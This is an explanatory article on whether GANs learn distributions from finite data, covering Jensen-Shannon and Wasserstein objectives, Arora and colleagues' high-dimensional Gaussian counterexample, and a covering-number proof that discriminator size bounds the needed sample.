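# Can GANs learn a distribution from enough data? What discriminator-class and covering-number arguments establish

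## What does it mean for a GAN to learn a distribution?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning method for producing new data that resemble an existing collection, such as photographs of faces or scans of handwritten digits. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) introduced the method. A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable parameters. The generator turns random noise into artificial samples. The discriminator, called the critic in some variants, scores each sample, real or artificial. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that real samples score higher than generated ones and adjusting the generator so that the difference shrinks. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until the fake notes pass for genuine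 ones.

Statisticians treat the training data as a finite sample from an unknown probability distribution. The generator also defines a distribution, that of its outputs when the noise is random. When the discriminator can no longer separate real samples from generated ones, whether we can conclude that the two distributions are the same or close depends on how closeness is measured, how much data there was and how good the discriminator is.

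*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) describes the older way to learn a distribution, which is to write down a probability density with adjustable parameters and pick the parameters that make the observed data most likely. With unlimited data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of the true density to the model's. A GAN has no such formula, so one can draw samples from the generator but cannot look up the probability it gives to a particular image. The generator's distribution may not even have a density, because the noise usually has far fewer dimensions than the image, so the outputs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. GANs therefore need another measure of success, which the discriminator provides.

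### The game, with a coin

Suppose the real data are tosses of a fair coin, written as −1 and +1. The generator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs +1 if the number falls below a threshold q, and −1 otherwise. The threshold q is its only parameter. The discriminator is a pair of scores between 0 and 1, one for each outcome, each estimating the probability that a sample with that value is real.

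If q starts at 0, the generator always outputs −1. In an equal mixture of real and generated samples, two out of every three −1s then come from the generator and every +1 comes from the coin, so the best scores are 1/3 for −1 and 1 for +1. If the generator jumped to the highest-scoring outcome, it would produce only +1, the best scores would swap, and the generator could switch back and forth forever. If q instead moves in small steps, with the scores refitted after each one, it settles at 1/2. Both scores are then 1/2, and the generator matches the coin's distribution exactly.

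Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the game as a single expression, which the discriminator's training maximises and the generator's training minimises. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, put it in a more general form:

$$\min_{G}\ \max_{D \in F}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{real}}[\phi(D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{gen}}[\phi(1 - D(x))]$$

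Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the distribution named beneath it, $F$ is the discriminator class (the set of functions the discriminator can compute), and $\phi$ is an increasing function that Arora and colleagues call the measuring function. The 2014 GAN uses $\phi(t) = \log t$. Setting $\phi(t) = t$ gives, up to a constant, the difference between the average scores on real and generated data. This is the objective of the Wasserstein GAN, whose critic can return any real number instead of a value between 0 and 1.

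The measuring function $\phi$ should be concave, so that $\phi(D) + \phi(1-D)$ never exceeds $2\phi(1/2)$. Then, when the two distributions coincide, the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 everywhere. The plain logarithm goes to minus infinity as the score approaches zero, so practitioners often use $\log(\delta + (1-\delta)t)$ with a small positive $\delta$, which never falls below $\log \delta$.

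### The 2014 result

What does the generator minimise if the discriminator is as good as it could possibly be? Goodfellow and colleagues answered this for the logarithmic objective. Write $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ for the densities of the two distributions. For a fixed generator, the objective is

$$\int \big[\, p_{\text{real}}(x) \log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x) \log(1 - D(x)) \,\big]\, dx .$$

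If $D$ may be any function at all, one can choose its value at each point $x$ separately. The problem at each point is to maximise $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$, where $a = p_{\text{real}}(x)$, $b = p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ and $y = D(x)$. The derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, vanishes at $y = a/(a+b)$, and so the best discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)} .$$

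Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, interprets this formula statistically. If a fair coin decides whether a sample comes from the real source or the generator, $D^*(x)$ is the probability that $x$ came from the real source.

The next step is to put $D^*$ back into the objective. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the real and generated distributions and let $M$ be their equal mixture, with density $(p_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{gen}})/2$. Each fraction inside a logarithm is half the ratio of a density to the mixture's density. Pulling out the two halves leaves

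$$\max_D = -\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P, Q),$$

where the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is the average of the two KL terms. It lies between 0 and log 2 (about 0.693, in natural logarithms) and equals 0 only when the distributions are identical. Against a perfect discriminator, then, the generator minimises Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the only optimum is to reproduce the real distribution. For the generator that always outputs −1, the objective is −0.955, which is −1.386 plus twice a divergence of 0.216. At q = 1/2 it falls to −1.386, its floor. (Arjovsky and colleagues print the definition of the divergence without the factor of one half, though the values they report agree with the version used here.)

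The proof takes a great deal for granted, and Goodfellow and colleagues said openly that they worked in a setting of infinite capacity.

- **Unrestricted discriminator.** $D$ can be any function, with no limit on size or smoothness. A real discriminator is a network with a fixed number of parameters.
- **Unlimited data.** The averages run over the true distributions, as if the supply of samples were endless. Training replaces them with averages over a finite sample.
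- **Exact optimisation.** The discriminator reaches its maximum for every generator, and the generator then reaches the overall minimum.
- **A capable generator.** Some setting of the generator's parameters has to produce the real distribution, or the optimum is out of reach.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generated distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator is optimal at every step and the updates are small enough. But the updates in that proof change the density itself, and the objective is convex in the density. Actual training changes network weights, for which no such convexity holds. Goodfellow and colleagues also noted that training the discriminator to completion at every step would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. In their experiments, they took one discriminator step for each generator step.

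### Distances that come from a class of scores

With $\phi(t) = t$ the objective has a simpler meaning. Take any class $F$ of functions that assign scores to samples, and ask how far apart the average scores of two distributions can be:

$$d_F(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in F} \big|\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[f(x)] \,\big| .$$

This is an integral probability metric, or IPM ("sup" means the largest value, or the limit if no function attains it). *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) lists the well-known distances that different choices of $F$ produce. If $F$ contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the IPM is twice the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. This is total variation distance under one common convention; the other omits the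 factor of two.

If $F$ contains every 1-Lipschitz function, meaning one whose values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points, the result is Wasserstein distance. Equivalently, Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The third case, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are, and takes $F$ to be the functions of norm at most 1 in the space that the kernel generates.

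The coin example shows how much the choice matters. The table compares the real coin with two bad generators, one that always outputs −1 and one that always outputs 0, a value the coin never takes. The MMD row uses the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$.

| Functions in F | Distance | Generator always −1 | Generator always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with values from −1 to 1 | Total variation (doubled) | 1 | 2 |
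| All 1-Lipschitz functions | Wasserstein | 1 | 1 |
| Norm at most 1 in the kernel's space | MMD | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Lines wx, with w from −1 to 1 | Gap between the means | 1 | 0 |

The constant 0 is the worse failure under total variation, slightly the better one under MMD, and tied with the other under Wasserstein distance. Linear discriminators cannot distinguish it from the real coin because both have mean 0.

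Jensen-Shannon divergence is an f-divergence, a broad class built from ratios of densities that also includes KL, and it is not an IPM. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance in both classes. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with two parallel vertical line segments in the plane, offset horizontally by θ, with one distribution spread evenly along each. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks smoothly as the segments approach each other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every nonzero θ, so a generator can't use it to determine which way to move.

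However, no one can search through every 1-Lipschitz function. Arjovsky and colleagues instead trained a network as the critic and clipped its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits how steep the network can be. They called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to impose the constraint but kept it because it was simple and already worked well. Training then minimises the IPM over networks of a certain size, which Arora and colleagues named the neural net distance.

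### Three readings of "learned"

In the weakest sense, a GAN has learned a distribution when its loss is small on the training sample. Let $\hat P$ be the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example. Training can estimate the distance between $\hat P$ and the generator's distribution, and a small value means that the discriminator can barely distinguish the generator's output from the training examples. If ten tosses of the coin come up +1 seven times, a generator with q = 0.7 matches the sample exactly under any distance, but its Wasserstein distance from the fair coin is 0.4.

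Under a stronger reading, a GAN learns the true distribution $P$ if the neural net distance between $P$ and the generated distribution is small. Training never measures this distance directly, so Arora and colleagues link it to the loss on the sample through a definition of generalisation. A GAN generalises, for a given distance, if the distance measured on samples is within a small error of the distance between the true and generated distributions. By a covering-number argument, a moderate sample is enough for the neural net distance, but for Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distance generalisation can fail with any realistic amount of data.

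Most people have a still stronger meaning in mind, that the generated distribution is close to the real one in a standard metric, such as Wasserstein distance, chosen without reference to the discriminator. In *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) distinguish the metric optimised in training from the metric used to evaluate the result. They point out that using the same metric for both favours small discriminator classes, because a small class makes the test easier to pass.

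If every function in $F$ is K-Lipschitz, the neural net distance is at most K times the Wasserstein distance, so closeness in Wasserstein distance implies closeness in neural net distance. The converse fails in the coin example. With straight lines as the discriminator class and unlimited tosses, the generator that always outputs 0 has a loss of zero but a Wasserstein distance of 1. More data would correct the generator with q = 0.7 but not this one.

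### Four sources of error

A GAN can miss the real distribution because its generator class is too small, because the sample is too small, because the discriminator class is too weak, or because training stops short of the optimum. Yang (2022), in *Learning Distributions by Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved an inequality that has one term for each. Let $H$ be the class of functions that defines the evaluation metric (all 1-Lipschitz functions, say), let $F$ be the discriminator class, and assume that $F$ contains −f whenever it contains f. If training returns a generator with distribution $Q$, then

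$$d_H(P, Q) \le \underbrace{\inf_{G} d_F(\hat P, Q_G)}_{\text{generator}} + \underbrace{\min\{d_F(P, \hat P),\, d_H(P, \hat P)\}}_{\text{sample}} + \underbrace{2\,\mathcal{E}(H, F)}_{\text{discriminator}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

The generator term is the smallest distance from the sample that any generator in the class achieves ("inf" is the counterpart of "sup" for smallest values). $\mathcal{E}(H,F)$ is the worst error in approximating a function in $H$ with one in $F$. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, is how much farther the trained generator is from the sample than that smallest distance.

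The proof has three steps. First, replacing a function in $H$ by its nearest match in $F$ changes each of the two averages by at most $\mathcal{E}(H,F)$, so $d_H(P,Q)$ is at most $d_F(P,Q)$ plus twice that error. Second, the triangle inequality gives $d_F(P,Q) \le d_F(P,\hat P) + d_F(\hat P, Q)$. Third, $d_F(\hat P, Q)$ is by definition at most the generator term plus $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. Applying the triangle inequality before replacing the functions gives $d_H(P,\hat P)$ in place of $d_F(P,\hat P)$, so the bound can use whichever is smaller. The inequality first appeared in *An error analysis of generative adversarial networks for learning distributions* (2021), without the optimisation term. Training with a fixed, finite set of noise draws adds another term, but drawing more noise shrinks it and requires only more computation.

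Reducing one of these errors can increase another. A larger discriminator class approximates $H$ better, but it also finds more accidental differences between the sample and the true distribution, so $d_F(P,\hat P)$ grows. The minimum keeps the sampling error from exceeding $d_H(P,\hat P)$, however large $F$ becomes. The generator term measures distance from the sample, not from the true distribution, so a generator that copies the sample brings it to zero. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this term drops to zero once the generator network is large enough relative to the number of training examples, because the network can then put its output arbitrarily close to the training points.

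Similar inequalities exist for the logarithmic objective. *Learning Brenier Potentials with Convex Generative Adversarial Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the Jensen-Shannon divergence by generator, discriminator, statistical and training errors, with the generator error measured against the true distribution. The inequality in *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) has two model errors and two sampling errors, one for the data and one for the noise. It has no training term because the paper assumes that the generator solves the training problem exactly.

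These inequalities explain optimisation error the least. Yang and Jiao and colleagues add $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ as a given number, and neither bound shows that a training algorithm will make it small. The loss curve doesn't reveal it either, because the distance $d_F(\hat P, Q)$ assumes the best discriminator in the class, whereas the training loss uses the current one. A poorly trained discriminator shows a smaller gap than the best one would, so the loss can look low while $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is still large.

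## Why does the original infinite-data argument not settle the question?

The 2014 theorem of Goodfellow and colleagues assumes an unrestricted discriminator and unlimited data. Arora and colleagues used an ordinary Gaussian to show that, when the data have many dimensions, a large sample cannot be treated as nearly unlimited under either Jensen-Shannon divergence or Wasserstein distance. A GAN trained on plenty of examples therefore need not end up near the real distribution.

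### Two samples from one Gaussian

Let $P$ be the Gaussian $N(0, I/d)$ in $d$ dimensions. Its coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, so the squared length of a draw averages 1. When $d$ is large, nearly every draw has length close to 1, so the draws lie in a thin shell with almost none near the centre.

Draw two independent samples of $m$ points each from $P$. Call their empirical distributions $\hat P$ and $\hat Q$, and think of $\hat P$ as the training set and $\hat Q$ as the output of a perfect generator. Arora and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - m^2 e^{-\Omega(d)}$,

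$$\mathrm{JS}(\hat P, \hat Q) = \log 2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad W(\hat P, \hat Q) \ge 1.1 ,$$

where $\Omega(d)$ stands for a quantity that grows at least in proportion to $d$. The distance between the underlying distributions is zero, since both samples come from $P$. If $m$ is a polynomial in $d$, such as $d^2$ or $d^3$, the probability tends to 1 as $d$ grows.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the training sample and the generated sample takes its largest possible value, log 2. Two draws from a continuous distribution almost surely differ, so the samples have no point in common. An unrestricted discriminator class contains the function that equals 1 on the training points and 0 on the generated points, which separates the samples perfectly.

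For the Wasserstein half, the difference between two independent draws is again Gaussian, with variance $2/d$ in each coordinate. Its squared length averages 2, so two draws typically lie $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ apart. With $d = 1000$ the standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.03. A distance below 1.1 is then some ten standard deviations from the average, and a Chernoff bound puts its probability below $10^{-23}$. Two samples of a million points form $10^{12}$ pairs, so the chance that even one pair is that close is below $10^{-11}$. All the mass in one sample must travel at least 1.1 to reach the other. (The printed proof puts the closest pair only at distance 1 or more, which is too weak for the result, but its own tail estimate gives about 1.38 when $d$ is large enough.)

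A companion lemma compares $\hat P$ with $P$ and gives the same two values. It applies even to a perfect generator with unlimited output, so drawing more noise does not help. A fresh draw from $P$ almost always lies more than 1.2 from every training point, so nearly all the mass has to move that far. The printed proof allows the $m$ points to be anywhere, which is too general, because a point at the origin is only about 1 away from nearly every draw, but the lemma holds for points drawn from $P$.

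### A broken generator with the better score

If a generator ignores its noise and always outputs the origin, its Wasserstein distance from the training sample is the average distance of the training points from the origin, which is about 1. A generator that matches the true distribution exactly has a distance of at least 1.1, so it does worse than the collapsed generator by this measure.

| Generator | True Wasserstein distance from P | Distance measured on samples |
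|---|---|---|
| Draws from P | 0 | At least 1.1 |
| Copies the training sample | At least 1.1 | Near 0 |
| Always outputs the origin | About 1 | About 1 |

The generator that copies the training samples scores better than any other, given enough draws from it to estimate its distribution. Jensen-Shannon divergence also favours copying, and its measured value is log 2 for both the perfect generator and the collapsed one.

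More data would eventually reverse the Wasserstein ranking, but only at sample sizes that no one could collect. With $d = 1000$ and $10^{20}$ training points, the chance that a fresh draw lies within 1.1 of any of them is still below one in a thousand. The perfect generator's distance from the sample is then at least 1.09 on average, and a generator that outputs only the origin is still closer.

The effect is severe in high dimensions, but a milder version appears with a coin. Suppose a coin lands +1 on 40% of tosses and −1 on the rest, and training compares one real toss with one generated toss at a time. A perfect generator's toss differs from the real one in 48% of comparisons, for an average distance of 0.96. A generator that always outputs −1 differs in only 40%, for an average of 0.8. Larger batches soon remove this bias for a coin. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein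 GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, cite a general theorem of this kind by Bellemare and colleagues and then look for the same false optima in image data.

Stanczuk and colleagues found that a generator returning actual images from the dataset had a higher average distance from batches of data than a fixed set of cluster centres did. A generator that outputs only the origin is the one-cluster case. They also trained face generators in two ways. A method that accurately tracked the Wasserstein distance between batches produced blurry faces, while the standard Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty (an extra loss term that keeps the critic's slope near 1) estimated the distance badly and produced realistic ones. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Stanczuk and colleagues attribute much of the problem to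 measuring distance pixel by pixel, which more data would not fix.

The counterexample does not contradict the good results of Wasserstein GANs because, as Arora and colleagues point out, training these GANs minimises the neural net distance rather than the Wasserstein distance.

### Which limit comes first

Statisticians have known for decades that the empirical distribution converges to the true one in Wasserstein distance. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) restates this for distributions on a compact space, where the distance goes to zero with probability 1 as the sample grows. This seems to conflict with the distance staying above 1.1.

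The two results take their limits in different orders. The classical theorem fixes $d$ and lets $m$ go to infinity, while the theorem of Arora and colleagues lets $d$ grow, with $m$ growing only polynomially in $d$. Their probability bound, $1 - m^2 e^{-\Omega(d)}$, gives no information once $m$ is exponential in $d$, so the theorem does not rule out convergence at those sample sizes.

Richard Dudley worked out the speed of convergence in the late 1960s. For $d > 2$ and a distribution with bounded support, the expected Wasserstein distance between the sample and the true distribution is at most a constant times $m^{-1/d}$. If the distribution has a density, the distance is also at least a constant times $m^{-1/d}$, so the rate is exact. The Gaussian has unbounded support, but *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives the same upper rate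 for any distribution with light enough tails, including the Gaussian. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a version that needs only a finite third moment, with a rate of $m^{-1/2}$ in one dimension and nearly that in two.

*Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains the lower bound with a volume argument. Balls of radius $r$ around the $m$ sample points have total volume proportional to $m r^d$. If $r$ is a small enough multiple of $m^{-1/d}$, the balls miss at least half of the true distribution's mass, and that half must travel at least $r$ to reach any sample point. The argument does not depend on the points being random, and Weed and Bach state their lower bound for any distribution on at most $m$ points. Choosing the $m$ images to memorise more carefully would therefore not improve the rate.

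Halving the error multiplies the required sample by $2^d$, which is about a million when $d = 20$ and about $10^{301}$ when $d = 1000$. For data inside a ball of diameter 1 in 100 dimensions, Fournier computes an explicit bound of $4.47/m^{1/100}$. Two distributions in that ball can never be more than 1 apart, so the bound is informative only when the number of samples $m$ exceeds roughly $10^{65}$.

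Stanczuk and colleagues tested the rate numerically at $d = 20$, close to the estimated intrinsic dimension of the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CelebA. They drew pairs of samples of up to 10,000 points each from a standard Gaussian and measured the distance between them. Extrapolating the trend, they found that reducing the distance to 0.1 would take samples of more than $10^{20}$ points. The exact figure is unreliable because the extrapolation covers sixteen orders of magnitude, but the trend matches the theory.

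Even with $d$ fixed, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between a distribution $P$ with a density and a finite sample from it does not converge to zero as the sample grows. Any finite set of points has probability zero under $P$, so the divergence is log 2 at every sample size. This problem does not arise in the 2014 theorem, which uses the true densities.

The Gaussian is still easy to learn. Someone who knew that the data came from a Gaussian with covariance $I/d$ would only have to estimate its mean, and the average of $m$ samples does that with an error of about $1/\sqrt m$ in any dimension. Ten thousand samples give a generator within about 0.01 of the true distribution in Wasserstein distance, but that generator would still be more than 1.1 away from the empirical distribution of those samples. The slow rate applies to the empirical distribution as an estimate of $P$, and estimators that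 exploit smoothness or low-dimensional structure can converge faster.

### Distributions that barely overlap

Unlimited data would remove the sampling problem, but not the obstacle that Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) identified in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*. They proved that, for common network types, a generator's outputs lie on surfaces of zero volume whenever the noise has fewer dimensions than the image. Real images probably also cluster near a low-dimensional surface.

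Two such surfaces rarely overlap by more than a negligible amount. Two curves drawn in a plane may cross, but after a tiny random nudge they meet only at isolated points, which have zero probability. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, except in the rare case where the surfaces line up, some discriminator separates the two distributions with perfect accuracy. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at log 2, as it did for the two parallel segments, and the perfect discriminator is flat around almost every point.

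To see whether trained networks do this, they took a DCGAN (a GAN built from convolutional networks) after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error fell quickly towards zero each time, even after 25 passes, when the samples looked remarkably good. It sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. That is too few to memorise a large training set, so a real difference between the distributions is more likely. Thin surfaces would produce such a difference, but so would any consistent flaw in the generated images.

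Their proposed remedy was to add random noise to the discriminator's inputs. Noise spreads each surface over the whole space, so that both distributions have densities and overlap. If $V$ is the average squared length of the noise and the noisy data fit in a ball of diameter $C$, then

$$W(P, Q) \le 2\sqrt V + 2C\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(P_{\text{noisy}}, Q_{\text{noisy}})} .$$

A small noisy divergence therefore guarantees closeness in Wasserstein distance, up to the size of the noise.

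Adding noise helps with distributions on thin surfaces but not with finite samples. Arora and colleagues blurred the two empirical distributions from their Gaussian example with noise drawn from $N(0, \sigma^2 I/d)$, whose typical length is $\sigma$. As long as $\sigma$ is below a small constant divided by $\sqrt{\log m}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the blurred distributions stays above $\log 2 - 1/m$ with high probability.

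The proof uses a ball of radius 0.2 around each of the $2m$ sample points. The points are far enough apart that the balls don't intersect, and together the balls contain nearly all of the noisy mass. Inside each ball, one of the two noisy densities is at least $m^2$ times the other, so the discriminator can identify which sample a noisy point came from. With $d = 1000$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a million points per sample, a noisy point's own source contributes at least about $e^{49{,}000}$ times as much density there as any other sample point. Much stronger noise would blur the samples together, but it would also enlarge the term $2\sqrt V$ and weaken the guarantee.

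A finite discriminator can exploit such gaps if it is large enough relative to the sample. *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes, observes that a network somewhat larger than $d^3$ can tell apart two sets of $d^3$ draws from the same Gaussian, because nearly all the points are at right angles to one another.

Less sensitive measures, such as the neural net distance, need far less data. According to *Sharp Rates of MMD Empirical Estimation with Power Kernels* (2026), energy distance, a relative of MMD, converges at a rate that does not depend on the dimension, though it is a slightly weaker metric than Wasserstein distance. With linear discriminators of slope at most 1, two samples of 10,000 points from the thousand-dimensional Gaussian are about 0.014 apart, close to the true distance of zero. The generator stuck at the origin does no worse, scoring about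 0.01.

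## How does a covering number bound the data a GAN needs?

Estimating the neural net distance takes far less data than estimating Wasserstein distance because a network of fixed size can compute only a limited variety of scores. Arora and colleagues proved that if the discriminator has $p$ parameters, a sample of order $p \log p$ is enough for the distance measured on samples to approximate the distance between the true distributions. The dimension of the data does not appear in the bound, although a network that reads larger images usually has more parameters.

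### One discriminator and all discriminators

If we choose a discriminator with scores between 0 and 1 before seeing any data, its average score on $m$ independent samples is likely to be close to its average under the true distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of bounded random quantities, the probability that the two averages differ by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-2mt^2}$. With 50,000 samples, the probability of a gap of 0.01 or more is below 1 in 10,000.

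GAN training picks the discriminator after seeing the sample, choosing the one that best separates the sample from the generator's output. The guarantee therefore has to hold for every discriminator in the class at once. If the class were finite, one could add up the failure probabilities of its discriminators, using a union bound. But a network's weights vary continuously, so the class is infinite and the sum gives no useful bound.

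Discriminators with nearly equal weights give nearly equal scores, so a finite subset can approximate the whole class. Such a subset is a net at scale $r$ if every discriminator in the class lies within $r$ of a discriminator in the subset, and the covering number is the size of the smallest net.

### The proof, step by step

Let the parameters $v$ of the discriminator $D_v$ lie in the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^p$. Assume that the discriminator is $L$-Lipschitz in its parameters, so that moving them a distance $s$ changes any score by at most $Ls$. Assume also that the measuring function $\phi$ takes values in $[-\Delta, \Delta]$ and is $L_\phi$-Lipschitz. Write $d_{F,\phi}$ for the GAN objective at its maximum over the discriminator class, minus the value $2\phi(1/2)$ that a discriminator gets by always answering 1/2. With $\phi(t) = t$ this is the neural net distance. The theorem covers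 any two distributions $P$ and $Q$ and at least $m$ samples from each. For some universal constant $c$, if

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{c\, p\, \Delta^2 \log(L L_\phi\, p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{then} \qquad \big|\, d_{F,\phi}(\hat P, \hat Q) - d_{F,\phi}(P, Q) \,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$.

It is enough to show that, for every $v$, replacing $P$ with $\hat P$ changes the average of $\phi(D_v)$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, and replacing $Q$ with $\hat Q$ changes the average of $\phi(1-D_v)$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. Each discriminator's objective then changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The best discriminator for the true distributions therefore has an objective at most $\varepsilon$ lower on the samples, so the maximum on the samples is at least the true maximum minus $\varepsilon$. The same argument, starting from the best discriminator for the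 samples, shows that the maximum on the samples is at most the true maximum plus $\varepsilon$.

**The net.** Set $r = \varepsilon/(8LL_\phi)$ and put as many points as possible into the unit ball with every pair more than $r$ apart. Every other point of the ball lies within $r$ of one of them, since otherwise there would be room for it too. Balls of radius $r/2$ around the chosen points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $1 + r/2$. Comparing volumes, there are at most $(1 + 2/r)^p \le (3/r)^p$ points, which is $(24LL_\phi/\varepsilon)^p$. (A cruder net accounts for the extra $p$ inside the theorem's logarithm.)

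**Concentration.** For a single net point, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average is off by more than $\varepsilon/4$ by $2\exp(-\varepsilon^2 m/(32\Delta^2))$.

**Union bound.** Adding up the failures over all the net points and both distributions gives a total below $e^{-p}$ once

$$m \ \ge\ \frac{32\Delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big[\, p \log\frac{24 L L_\phi}{\varepsilon} + p + \log 4 \,\Big].$$

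The number of discriminators in the net is exponential in $p$, but each additional sample multiplies every failure probability by the same factor below 1. The number of samples needed for all of these discriminators therefore grows only linearly in $p$.

**Extension to all discriminators.** Take any $v$ and let $v'$ be its nearest net point. Replacing $v$ by $v'$ changes each average by at most $LL_\phi r = \varepsilon/8$, whether the average runs over $P$ or $\hat P$. The gap for $v$ is then at most

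$$\underbrace{\varepsilon/8}_{v \text{ to } v' \text{ under } P} + \underbrace{\varepsilon/4}_{\text{gap at } v'} + \underbrace{\varepsilon/8}_{v' \text{ to } v \text{ under } \hat P} = \ \varepsilon/2 .$$

The same steps work for $Q$, which completes the proof.

### A million parameters

With scores in $[0,1]$, $\phi(t) = t$, a million parameters in the unit ball, $L = 10$ and a target error of 0.1, the net has scale $0.1/80 = 0.00125$ and at most $2400^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the failure probability at each point by $2e^{-0.00125m}$. Since $\log 2400 \approx 7.78$, a union bound that keeps the total failure probability to about $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ requires $0.00125\,m$ to reach about 8.78 million, so $m$ must be about 7 billion.

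The bound requires 140,000 times as many images as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. With 50,000 images, the same calculation covers only discriminators with at most six parameters. With a million parameters, it would take 52 million samples to guarantee an error of at most 1, which is trivial because scores in $[0,1]$ can never produce a distance above 1.

A finer net, which leaves more of the allowed error for the concentration step, lowers the requirement only to about 2.5 billion samples. $L = 10$ is also an optimistic assumption. Arora and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of layers, though the bound depends only on its logarithm. With $L = 10^{20}$, the requirement rises from 7 billion to 42 billion. The logarithmic objective also needs more samples. With $\phi(t) = \log(0.01 + 0.99t)$, whose values range from $-4.6$ to 0, an error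 of 0.1 in the objective takes about 230 billion.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. The proof allows for the worst distribution and the worst weights in the ball, and a discriminator trained on real photographs may need far fewer samples. The theorem does establish that a sample growing linearly in $p$ and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, whereas the Wasserstein rate required a sample exponential in the dimension.

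### Why the generator's size does not appear

The generator's size matters less than the discriminator's because the objective is a sum of two averages, and only one of them uses the training data. That average, of $\phi(D_v)$ over real samples, does not involve the generator. So if the sample represents $P$ well for every discriminator, it does so whatever generator the training produces, even though the generator's weights depend on the sample.

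The other average uses generated samples, which can be drawn afresh after the generator is fixed, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them as if the generator had been fixed in advance. Arora and colleagues use this to extend the theorem to a whole training run. If training passes through $K$ generators with $\log K \le p$, a sample of the same order guarantees an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at every step simultaneously, with probability at least $1 - e^{-p}$.

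The proof adds the failure probabilities of all $K$ generators, which increases the bracket in the union bound by at most $p$. In the example above, covering up to $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$ training steps raises the requirement from 7.0 to 7.8 billion samples. Each step would have to draw billions of new generated samples, which takes computation but no more real data. With an unlimited supply of noise, the second average is exact and the bound no longer depends on $K$.

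If training reuses one fixed set of noise draws, however, the bound also depends on the generator's complexity. For this case, Yang adds a term equal to twice an IPM over the functions $D(G(z))$, which combine a discriminator with a generator.

### From the loss to the trained generator

The theorem compares two distances for a given generator, but does not compare the trained generator with the best one available. Zhang and colleagues did this with what statisticians call an oracle inequality, which measures a method against a competitor that knows the true distribution. Let $Q$ be the distribution of a generator whose distance from the sample is within $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the smallest possible. Then

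$$d_F(P, Q) - \inf_G d_F(P, Q_G) \ \le\ 2\, d_F(P, \hat P) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} .$$

By the triangle inequality, $d_F(P,Q)$ is at most $d_F(P,\hat P) + d_F(\hat P, Q)$. The trained generator nearly minimizes the distance to the sample, so $d_F(\hat P, Q)$ is at most $d_F(\hat P, Q_G) + \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ for any competitor $G$. By the triangle inequality again, $d_F(\hat P, Q_G)$ is at most $d_F(\hat P, P) + d_F(P, Q_G)$. The sampling error $d_F(P,\hat P)$ therefore appears twice, which explains the factor of 2. Yang's inequality has only one such term because it measures the generator error from the sample.

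The only statistical quantity left to bound is $d_F(P,\hat P)$, which depends on the discriminator class and not on the generator class. The inequality therefore holds equally well for a small generator class and for one that contains every distribution, and it also holds for a generator that copies the training sample. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on GANs with MMD losses whose bounds do include the generator class. The overall error in that work is still of order $1/\sqrt m$, but Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their own bound could be sharpened.

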